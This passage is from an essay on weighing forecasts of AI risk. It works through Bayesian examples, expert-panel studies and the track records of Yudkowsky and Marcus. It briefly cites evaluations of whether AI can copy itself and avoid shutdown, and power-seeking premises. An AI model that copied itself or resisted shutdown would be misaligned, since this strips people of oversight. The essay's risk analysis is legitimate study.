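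We can do a simplified calculation with invented starting figures. Suppose a reader considers three explanations for superforecasters' low forecasts about AI: the forecasters underestimate change of every kind, including dangers; they underestimate only test results; or they are unbiased and have been unlucky. Suppose also that the reader would put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if the first explanation is true and 1% otherwise. As before, biased forecasters guess too low 90% of the time and unbiased ones 50% of the time.

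| | Before any results | After one forecast that was too low | After six independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little change of every kind | 30% | 36% | 49% |
| Wrong only about tests | 30% | 36% | 49% |
| No bias | 40% | 27% | 2% |
| **Reader's estimate of the risk** | **3.7%** | **4.3%** | **5.4%** |

The benchmark results can nearly rule out bad luck, but they can't distinguish the first explanation from the second, because we would expect the same misses under both. This reader's estimate will never pass 5.5%, no matter how many more benchmarks the superforecasters underestimate. Larsen's "no update" is therefore too strong for a reader who starts from these figures, as is the view that benchmark errors have no bearing on risk. To separate the two kinds of bias, we would need forecasts about what AI does outside tests.

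### Where the links break

A project in the spring of 2023 shows that little of the disagreement about AI risk concerns capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week debate between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. By the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 20%. But the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried experts gave 88%.

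Suppose the sceptics still put the chance of such AI too low, and it is certain to arrive. Their 0.12% estimate for the catastrophe would then rise only to 0.13%, assuming that the catastrophe requires such AI and that the rest of their reasoning stays the same.

The project identified four main sources of disagreement. They are a useful list of the links between a capability claim and a risk claim.

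| Link | How an underestimate of AI's abilities could matter | Where the link breaks |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will far exceed human ability | Earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare | The sceptic may already expect it and not think it deadly |
| Whether AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction | More capable systems may pursue bad goals more effectively | A test score doesn't show what a system is trying to do |
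| Whether killing everyone will stay difficult | Greater skill may remove obstacles | Skill on tests may not work in the physical world |
| How well society will respond | Faster progress may outrun governments | The answer depends on politics and institutions |

Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried expert said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. If that assumption produced both their low benchmark forecasts and their low estimates of risk, both have the same fault, which is the best argument for extending the discount to their risk estimates. But the assumption worked well for forecasters on most of the tournament's other questions, so it is not always a mistake.

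Both groups also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects did little to change either group's views. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust a group's risk estimates for 2100 if that group turns out to be right about 2030.

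One way to avoid an all-or-nothing answer is to ask forecasters about each step of an argument separately. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses an exercise in which superforecasters gave probabilities for the premises of his argument that AI could be an existential danger. A reader can discount their figures for the premises about capability without discounting the others. Carlsmith remains unsure how much to defer to forecasters' numbers on long-term questions when he doesn't find the reasoning behind them persuasive.

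### A test case in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* quantifies one of these links. The median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

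By the experts' own reckoning, their headline figure was about five times too low because they had misjudged what AI could do. A reader can correct it just by combining their conditional estimate with a fact they didn't know, without distrusting their views on epidemics.

A later experiment complicates this. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Beforehand, 77 forecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks.

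| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI, and the superforecasters came closest. That counts against the idea that superforecasters always expect too little from AI. Larsen had said he knew of no systematic forecasts by superforecasters about AI's real-world effects, and this is a small set of them. The evidence is weak because the two percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, and the models dated from summer 2025.

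The trial also showed that a model could match top virologists at answering questions and still give novices no measurable help in the laboratory. When the forecasters learned this, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 who answered again did not change their estimates. Asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, they raised their estimate to 0.7%, slightly more than double. So they expected a surprising laboratory result to carry over only partly to the risk of an outbreak.

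The survey began after AI had passed the virology test, so by the earlier experts' reasoning, these forecasters' starting estimate of the risk should have been close to 1.5%, but it was 0.3%. They were different people answering a slightly different question, and some may have been counting on safeguards, which the earlier experts thought could, if strong, reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Whatever the reason for the gap, the fivefold correction is less certain than it first looked.

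### What distrust does to a number

Suppose a reader does decide to trust a panel less on risk. How much the reader's estimate should change depends on what the reader would believe without the panel. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

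P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound.

Say a panel puts the risk from AI at 1%. You think there is a 10% chance that the panel is badly wrong, in which case you would put the risk at 20%. Your estimate would then be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. If the panel had said 50% and you had the same doubts, your estimate would be 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20%, or 47%.

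| Panel's figure | Your figure if the panel is wrong | Estimate with a 10% chance that it is wrong | Estimate with a 50% chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 20% | 47% | 35% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 45% | 25% |

Distrusting experts moves your estimate towards whatever you would otherwise believe. This raises the estimate in the first row and lowers it in the other three, so learning that experts make mistakes doesn't by itself favour either side. In the first example, 2 of the 2.9 percentage points come from the 20%, and anyone who uses such a figure should say where it came from. Someone who distrusts a sceptical panel and adopts a famous warner's estimate instead is still relying on an expert.

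Doubt about the argument behind an estimate matters most when the estimate is extreme. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, the risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They add that doubt lowers extremely high estimates in the same way. Someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe therefore needs as reliable an argument as someone who is 99% sure of safety.

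They also look for evidence of how often technical arguments fail, rather than relying only on famous blunders. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital studies suggest that 1–2% of drug doses are wrong, even though lives depend on them. Neither figure measures the reliability of AI forecasts, but both suggest that nobody should treat the chance of a serious flaw as negligible.

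Some people argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy". He is criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the results of a radical technology, that people talk themselves into fearing AI, and that we should go ahead with it. Alexander responds that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, we would have no idea what it would do, and nobody would find that reassuring.

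One possible defence of Cowen is that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't either. Alexander answers with a different base rate. He says that about a dozen times, a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, which wiped out its predecessor. The first comparison suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%, and being uncertain gives us no reason to choose one over the other.

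Cowen observes that destruction is easier to describe than all the ways a society might adapt, so a long chain of reasoning about the dangers of AI may feel more convincing than it should. That is a good reason to give such reasoning less weight, but not to treat the risk as zero.

The opposite inference, that AI will probably kill us because experts were wrong about how fast it would improve, also treats ignorance as evidence. Alexander says that a claim we know nothing about should get a 50% chance, but his example is a question made of nonsense words. We know a good deal about AI, so someone who gives a 50% chance of extinction has to argue for that figure, just as Cowen has to argue for a low one.

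The same caution applies to disagreement among experts. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* notes that confusion in a field is usually a sign of safety, since physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter couldn't have built an atomic bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is an exception because companies can make it more powerful without understanding how it works. If they are right, disagreement among experts shouldn't reassure us, but it doesn't show that the danger is large either.

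### Arguments from stakes

As Ord's point about stakes showed, people can guard against an expert being wrong without trusting the expert less. The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He compares hospital emergency departments, which treat many people for heart attacks they are not having because missing a real one is so bad, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent person. Both have to decide under uncertainty, and they set the burden of proof by which mistake would do more harm.

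Ord and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Suppose we trust the physicists enough to put the chance of a serious error in their safety argument at only one in 10,000, and we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong would then have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified such a low figure, and they wanted more analysis before anyone treated the latest safety report as final.

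On a simple expected-value view, a precaution is worth taking if the risk multiplied by the share of it that the precaution removes is greater than its cost as a share of what we could lose. Consider three precautions that would each halve the risk.

| Cost, as a share of what we could lose | Worth taking if the risk is above | At the panel's 1% | At the adjusted 2.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
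| 1% | 2% | No | Yes |
| 5% | 10% | No | No |

Doubting the panel changes only our decision about the middle precaution, so much of the quarrel over whom to trust may make no difference to what we should do. Some sceptics in the 2023 project made this point. One called a 1% risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to change if the chance of 60% of humanity dying were 25% rather than 1%.

Critics object that this reasoning would justify any alarming claim if the imagined disaster is large enough. Ord and colleagues consider the claim that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can completely disprove it, so by this reasoning perhaps nobody should ever drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

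Price discusses the same objection under its usual name, Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss can force us to do almost anything. He replies that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Price's reply weakens the comparison with pencils. Even the sceptics' 0.12% amounts to nearly ten million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

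Halting AI could also lead to many deaths, for example by delaying medical treatments. We therefore have to compare the plausible harms of halting it with those of continuing, because the two don't simply cancel out.

### Warnings that have not come true

If sceptics should lose credibility when AI does what they said it wouldn't, so should people who warn of danger when the danger doesn't appear. It is hard to decide how much. Alexander gives the example of a doctor who warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an untested drug might be unsafe. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 milligrams and at 500, and the patient takes the drug and is fine each time. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander concludes that when something is bound to happen eventually, a warning that it *might* happen now doesn't count as a failed prediction if it doesn't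 happen. He thinks critics of AI safety make the patient's mistake when they mock people for worrying about each larger model in turn.

One reader objected that the example assumes what is in dispute. Every drug is deadly at some dose, so the doctor was certain to be right in the end, but we don't know that AI becomes deadly at some level of ability. When the danger is uncertain, each increase in ability that passes without disaster should reduce our belief in it a little.

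Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If it is, it will cause harm at one of the next 20 steps, such as new generations of AI models, and each step is equally likely. The chance that the first five steps pass without harm is 15 in 20, or 75%, if the danger is real and 100% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, if those five steps pass without harm, your estimate that the danger is real should fall to 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5), or about 43%.

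| Quiet steps so far | Chance that the danger is real | Chance that it strikes at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 43% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 15 | 20% | 4.0% |
| 19 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

The two columns move in opposite directions until the last step, because each step without harm makes the warning less credible but, if the warning is true, leaves fewer steps on which the harm could occur. After 15 steps without harm, the warner is probably wrong, but the next step calls for more caution than the first did.

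How much quiet steps should lower your belief in a warning depends heavily on the timing the warner gave. If the warner had put 80% of the danger in the first five steps, five quiet steps would cut your belief from 50% to 17%. If the warner had spread the danger evenly over 1,000 steps, your belief would stay at almost 50%, but the chance of disaster at the next step would be only about 0.05%. So a warning whose timing is vague enough for it to stay credible after many quiet years gives little reason for urgency about the next one.

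A warning has failed if it said that disaster *would* come by a given date or from a particular system, and no disaster came. Wulfstan's warning that the world was nearing its end failed on any ordinary reading of "near". A warner who moves the date after each failure has failed each time. As with other forecasts, the penalty should grow with the warner's confidence. If a model causes no catastrophe, that favours the view that it was harmless by 10 to 1 over a warning that gave catastrophe a 90% chance, but by only about 1.05 to 1 over a warning that gave it a 5% chance.

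A warning is untested until the conditions it describes occur. For example, the harmlessness of weaker systems doesn't refute the claim that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. It may still count against the reasons for that claim, if those reasons also implied that weaker systems would cause trouble.

Many warnings fall between these cases. Buck Shlegeris's estimate of perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI ends normal life within a year can soon be checked, but a year without that outcome would favour a sceptic who had said 0% by only 1.25 to 1. If Evan Hubinger's estimate for extinction within a decade were exactly 10%, ten years without extinction would favour the same sceptic by only 1.11 to 1.

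It is also hard to infer safety from survival when the danger would leave no survivors. Ord and colleagues describe how a safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, at Brookhaven in New York, relied partly on the Earth's having survived so far. The machine ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the gap in this reasoning. Anyone able to ask about the risk must live on a planet that survived, even if most planets don't. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found the risk to be extremely small, but they needed other evidence to show it.

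For AI, the other evidence could come from smaller failures. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a theory that predicts a major disaster also predicts smaller, more frequent ones, because those can be counted. The two groups in the 2023 project had already agreed on something like this. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would make them more worried, and the worried experts would be less worried if evaluators had found none by 2030.

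## Two worked examples: a prominent warner and a prominent sceptic

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Gary Marcus both make forecasts about AI, and their opponents often bring up their past mistakes. Yudkowsky thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who sold a machine-learning company to Uber, thinks today's methods won't lead to human-level AI without other ideas. To treat them alike, we need to record the same things for each forecast: what he claimed, when, how confidently, what happened, how the forecast was selected, and how it bears on his current claims.

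### The case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that all humanity could hope for was to "die with dignity". Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, replied that readers should give his estimate of the danger no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel agreed that the risk deserves extremely serious attention, and he was not telling people to ignore Yudkowsky.

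His oldest example is from 1999, when Yudkowsky was about twenty and expected advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, "no later than 2010". Yudkowsky thought people were virtually certain to misuse it, and that it would probably wipe out humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". To build it, the team was designing a programming language that it expected to solve problems no other language realistically could. Neither the nanotechnology nor the AI arrived.

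In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky also imagined a small team in a basement who, with little computing power, find a few deep insights and write a program that can rewrite itself. When Hanson asked how big the jump would be, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 100 billion billion in little more than a week. He reasoned partly that a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte and that a small improvement in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated knowledge mattered more, and AI's development has fit his view better.

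Garfinkel's other examples are harder to judge. He says Yudkowsky treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, relied on a mathematical argument about rational choice that later critics found weak, and never publicly took account of his misses. Whether the first two were mistakes depends on whether the critics are right.

Garfinkel calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says a fuller review would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post. Like the lists of famous failures, Garfinkel's list can only refute the view that its subject is hardly ever wrong, which is roughly how he uses it.

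The nanotechnology example is also less relevant to Yudkowsky's judgment about danger than it looks. He warned about what would happen once the technology existed. It was never built, so his date was wrong but his claim about the danger is untested. Both of his clear misses therefore come from predicting a capability too early, as Simon and Minsky did.

### The replies

One commenter called Garfinkel's conclusion plainly false, arguing that anyone who makes big claims in a new field will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly never made such claims. Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker doesn't necessarily give accurate probabilities, and that he was only questioning Yudkowsky's probabilities. The commenter replied that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. That would have been a good reason to read Yudkowsky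 in 2005, but by 2022, as Garfinkel pointed out, Garfinkel's readers already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

The same commenter warned that judging people by their visible misses favours those who say little or mostly repeat a consensus. The people we then defer to may themselves be deferring to someone else. Huang's simulated scientists had a similar problem when they listened to the colleagues with the best records.

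Another objection was that Yudkowsky was very young in 1999 and has repeatedly disowned his views from before about 2002. Garfinkel had already mentioned his age, but thought the example still mattered because the warning was so similar to the current one about AI and had helped motivate Yudkowsky to found an institute. Garfinkel added that older forecasts are generally easier to judge. Giving early work less weight is fair, but the choice matters a lot here because both clear misses are from that period.

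Some readers complained that the post's neutral title hid a one-sided list. Garfinkel had labelled the list one-sided in several places, but people who pass the examples on may leave out the label. Another reader suggested counting Nate Soares, who came to the field later and gives similar odds of disaster, as a second opinion. Someone replied that Soares could hardly have become director of Yudkowsky's institute if he had disagreed, so his agreement adds little.

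Suppose Yudkowsky puts the risk at 99% and four other researchers each put it at 10%. Giving all five equal weight, which corresponds to Garfinkel's advice, produces an average of about 28%. Giving Yudkowsky half of the total weight raises the average to about 55%, and ignoring him lowers it to 10%. Even without extra weight, Yudkowsky nearly triples the estimate because his number is so extreme.

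### The disagreement with Christiano

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training AI on human feedback. Both thought AI could end the world, but Yudkowsky expected fairly ordinary progress until a sudden break, while Christiano expected steady growth that would itself become overwhelming. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including breaks in trends, AI companies' profits and future spending. They struggled to agree on terms because both expected existing trends to continue for a while.

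Christiano and Yudkowsky did differ on whether AI would reach a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to the AI Forecast Ledger website's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

If we take Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%, the result was twice as probable under his forecast as under Christiano's. A reader who had trusted them equally and used the log-score weights from the earlier section would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight on similar questions. But both men thought a gold medal was unlikely, and a forecast of 50% would have scored better than either of theirs. Yudkowsky's forecast was still much closer to the outcome than the superforecasters' was the following year.

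Correcting for someone's old mistakes can also backfire. A reader who remembered 1999 and 2001 might have decided that Yudkowsky always expects things too early and cut his 16% to 8%, which would have made this forecast worse.

Yudkowsky claims other successes. He says, for example, that events have fitted his side of the 2008 debate better than Hanson's and that he recognised the importance of human-level AI early. One critic objected that such claims are too vague to count as a track record and that only scored probabilities should count. Another commenter pointed out that this critic had welcomed Garfinkel's list of failures, which had no scored probabilities either. The second commenter's complaint is fair, because requiring scored probabilities would exclude most of the failures as well as most of Yudkowsky's claimed successes, leaving little besides the Olympiad forecast.

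Events since then support parts of his view. His 2017 claim that inventions often seem decades away shortly before they appear fits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis well, which forecasters had not expected for years. AI also now helps speed up AI research, as he expected, but the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project estimates is far smaller than the jump he described in 2008. The work also takes enormous computing power. A post quoted in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) puts OpenAI's agreements to buy computing at $750 billion through 2030. Christiano looks right to have told Yudkowsky that he was not confident enough that AI would keep scaling up.

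| Claim | Date | Confidence | Outcome | How selected | Relevance now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction likely | 1999 | A "guess" about the date, near-certainty about misuse | Date wrong, danger untested | By a critic, as a failure | Similar in form to his AI warning, but very old |
| His team builds AI around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | "Probably" | Wrong | By a critic, as a failure | Dates for AI |
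| A small team with little computing power causes a sudden leap | 2008 | High, no number | Looks wrong about computing; a later sudden leap is still possible | By a critic, as a failure | How AI might become dangerous |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2021 | At least 16% | Happened | Two opponents compared forecasts in advance | What AI can do |
| Inventions can seem decades away shortly before they arrive | 2017 | High, no number | Fits the Riemann result | As a success, after the event | Trust in distant dates |
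| AI will almost certainly kill everyone | 2022 | Nearly 100% | Untested | His main claim | The claim in dispute |

This record justifies discounting Yudkowsky's confidence when he describes in detail how AI will arrive. It doesn't justify moving his predicted dates later by a fixed amount, because his clearest recent forecast erred in the other direction. He has almost no record on the danger itself. Garfinkel's advice to give Yudkowsky no extra weight seems right, though more because his estimate of the danger is untested than because of what he wrote in 1999.

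Someone who knew only his two clear misses would put him among the failed prophets and might ignore him completely, without good reason. Trusting his 99% after hearing only about the Olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis would also be unjustified.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus's best-known forecast is the title of an essay he published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning is the method behind almost all of today's leading AI, and some of its greatest successes came shortly after the essay. By June, AI had scored far higher on the MATH benchmark than forecasters expected, and ChatGPT came out in November.

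The essay is more cautious than its title and gives no dates or probabilities. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", meaning that enlarging systems might soon bring smaller benefits. He said that scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI systems to improve predictably with size and data, might not hold for ever. He also thought researchers would very likely need to bring back symbols, the explicit rules and representations used in older AI programs.

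Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. He stood by its concerns two years after it appeared, in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. His explanation of the essay resembles the defence people offer for Rutherford and Hinton, that the expert meant something narrower. It is partly justified, because the essay does say that scaling wouldn't produce real understanding. But Marcus repeated the broad claim in later years, and "hitting a wall" is a poor description of what deep learning did next. Marcus was not generous to Hinton either. The essay opens with Hinton's five-year forecast about radiologists and leaves out his remark that it might take ten.

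The narrower claim is harder to judge. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that all four of the main sources of progress he identified in 2025 have kept working, including pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. But two of the four, giving models more time to reason and building them into agents, are newer than the scaling Marcus criticised, so progress has not come from size alone.

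The combination of methods he prefers has also had some success. The Riemann proof came from a deep-learning model working with Lean, a symbolic system. But Gemini Deep Think reached the Olympiad gold standard by writing its proofs in ordinary language, so deep learning can do difficult mathematics without a symbolic checker.

### Marcus's bets

Unlike many sceptics, Marcus has said in advance what would prove him wrong. In 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, described five tests. AI would have to pass at least three:

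- follow a film and explain the characters' motives
- do the same for a novel
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Marcus put up $100,000 and other people raised the total to $500,000, but Musk had not replied when the article appeared.

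In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it, and in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* he reported that an investor had offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk accepted neither bet, and his forecast failed. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and Marcus again offered to bet $1 million against it.

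One enthusiast did accept a bet. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed terms with Marcus on 30 December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage explain that Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Some are things an ordinary adult can do, such as following a film. Others would challenge the most talented people, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book or an Oscar-quality screenplay, or making a Nobel-quality discovery, all with little or no human help.

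If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At those odds, a bettor who cared only about the money would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side, but only 9% sure to take Marcus's. The terms include a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, so we can't score him as if he had stated a probability.

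The threshold helps Marcus as well, because AI loses if it fails at any three tasks. It could do seven perfectly, including making a Nobel-quality discovery, and still lose because it can't write an outstanding novel, write an outstanding screenplay or master a new video game within hours. A win for Marcus would therefore be weak evidence that AI was not very capable.

In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed feats before 2030. If those feats are the five tests from 2022, forecasters expected him to win the Brundage bet, which has harder tasks, and lose the one he offered Musk.

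In September 2026 Marcus wrote that AI still appeared to have solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. That count is probably too low. A reviewer already thought at the end of 2025 that AI could perhaps pass the reading test, and the mathematical results of autumn 2026 make the proof-conversion task look much easier than it did. The judges may disagree, but Marcus shouldn't be the one who decides how many tasks have been solved.

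### Marcus's yearly predictions

Marcus also publishes lists of predictions and grades them himself. These predictions are a better sample of his judgment than the title of one essay, because he chose them before he knew the outcomes.

Marcus made seven predictions for 2024, including that there would be no massive advance and no solution to hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems invent. In *Review of past predictions*, he called all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for OpenAI's new o3 model. A critic who graded them gave him 3.25 points, because the critic thought that companies had adopted AI extremely quickly rather than modestly, and that models trained to reason step by step were a massive advance. The critic conceded that a score of four wouldn't be crazy, and another reader sided with Marcus on almost every point.

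The prediction about a massive advance shows why they disagreed. Marcus had used GPT-5 as his yardstick, and it didn't come out in 2024, although in January a prediction market had put the chance that it would at 76%. Marcus gave no number, but if he had put 90% on there being no GPT-5, he would have given the actual outcome 3.75 times the probability that the market did (90% against 24%). He deserves credit for that. But reasoning models appeared in the same year and later helped AI solve hard mathematical problems, so he was probably wrong about the progress he was using GPT-5 to measure.

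He made 25 predictions for 2025: 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. If "high confidence" means about 90%, we would expect about 15 to be correct, so by his own count he was well calibrated.

However, many of the 17 predictions were safe. Marcus predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue, that the United States would still have little AI regulation, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Nearly all the others were also predictions that something would continue or would fail to happen. Alexander's futurist, who always says that nothing will change, would have done almost as well. Marcus differs from the futurist because he names tests he would accept and because some of his predictions contradicted prominent people.

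One of these was that no single system would solve more than four of the bet's ten tasks by the end of 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a blogger graded twelve forecasts about that year and marked only this one as simply correct. Most of the others overestimated AI, but the blogger notes that people who make striking short-term forecasts are likely to be enthusiasts. AI Forecast Ledger has the same selection problem because it tracks the "loudest" predictions. Four of its five settled forecasts had failed by August 2026, all by predicting too much too soon.

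Todd compared a wider range of forecasters and reached the opposite conclusion, that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Marcus looks good next to Musk, but Musk is easy to outperform.

His record on financial predictions is mixed. He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large sum, but it did, at a valuation of over $150 billion, and he admits he was "flat out wrong about investors". He then suggested, with medium confidence, that the valuations of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose sharply. He was more accurate in predicting that profits would stay modest or nonexistent for companies that sell AI models.

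Although he doubts what AI can do, he has also predicted that it will cause harm. In December 2022 he warned that people would soon die in cases linked to chatbots, and he counts a death in 2023 as confirmation. He also warned then of AI-generated misinformation, which did spread but, he says, has done less damage than he feared.

He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and doubted that many people would publicly disagree, but they soon did. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as saying in September that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying he thought so too. Neither defined AGI. The model they were discussing, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on a test of learning unfamiliar environments under standard conditions, and 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning between requests. The standard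 in the Brundage bet requires far broader abilities than one such test can show, so the prediction remains open.

| Claim | Date | Confidence | Outcome | How selected | Relevance now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning is hitting a wall | March 2022 | Flat in the title, hedged in the text | Wrong as the title puts it; unsettled for AGI | His best-known forecast | Limits of current methods |
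| People will die in cases linked to chatbots | December 2022 | Not stated | Happened, by his account | By him, as a success | Near-term harm |
| No GPT-5 or other massive advance in 2024 | March 2024 | Not stated | Right about GPT-5, probably wrong about the advance | From a list made in advance | Pace of progress |
| No AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | April 2024 | Offered $1 million | Right | Reply to a loud forecast | Near-term AGI claims |
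| AI won't do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | December 2024 | The odds don't show it | Open | Agreed with an opponent | Breadth of AI's abilities |
| 17 predictions for 2025 | Start of 2025 | High | 16 right, by his count | A complete list made in advance | Reliability and adoption |
| AI companies' values could start to fall in 2025 | Start of 2025 | Medium | Wrong for OpenAI | From a list made in advance | Investment |
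| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | For 2026 | Flat | Open | From a list made in advance | Near-term AGI claims |

By his own count, Marcus was right about 23 of his 24 predictions (seven for 2024 and 17 for 2025), or 96%. Using the critic's score for 2024 lowers this to 80%, and counting only his best-known error lowers it to 0%. A reader who relied on that error might have concluded that anything Marcus doubts will happen soon, and so accepted Musk's date of 2025.

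The evidence therefore supports little or no discount when Marcus says that a product will be unreliable next year or that AGI won't arrive within months. It supports a larger discount when he suggests that deep learning has little room left to improve, especially in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer. That discount can't be quantified well because he gave no probabilities for the claims that went wrong. He has made too few checkable predictions about AI's dangers to justify either extra trust or a discount on that subject, and his doubts about AGI are not a forecast that AI will be safe.

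### Two responses to the Riemann proof

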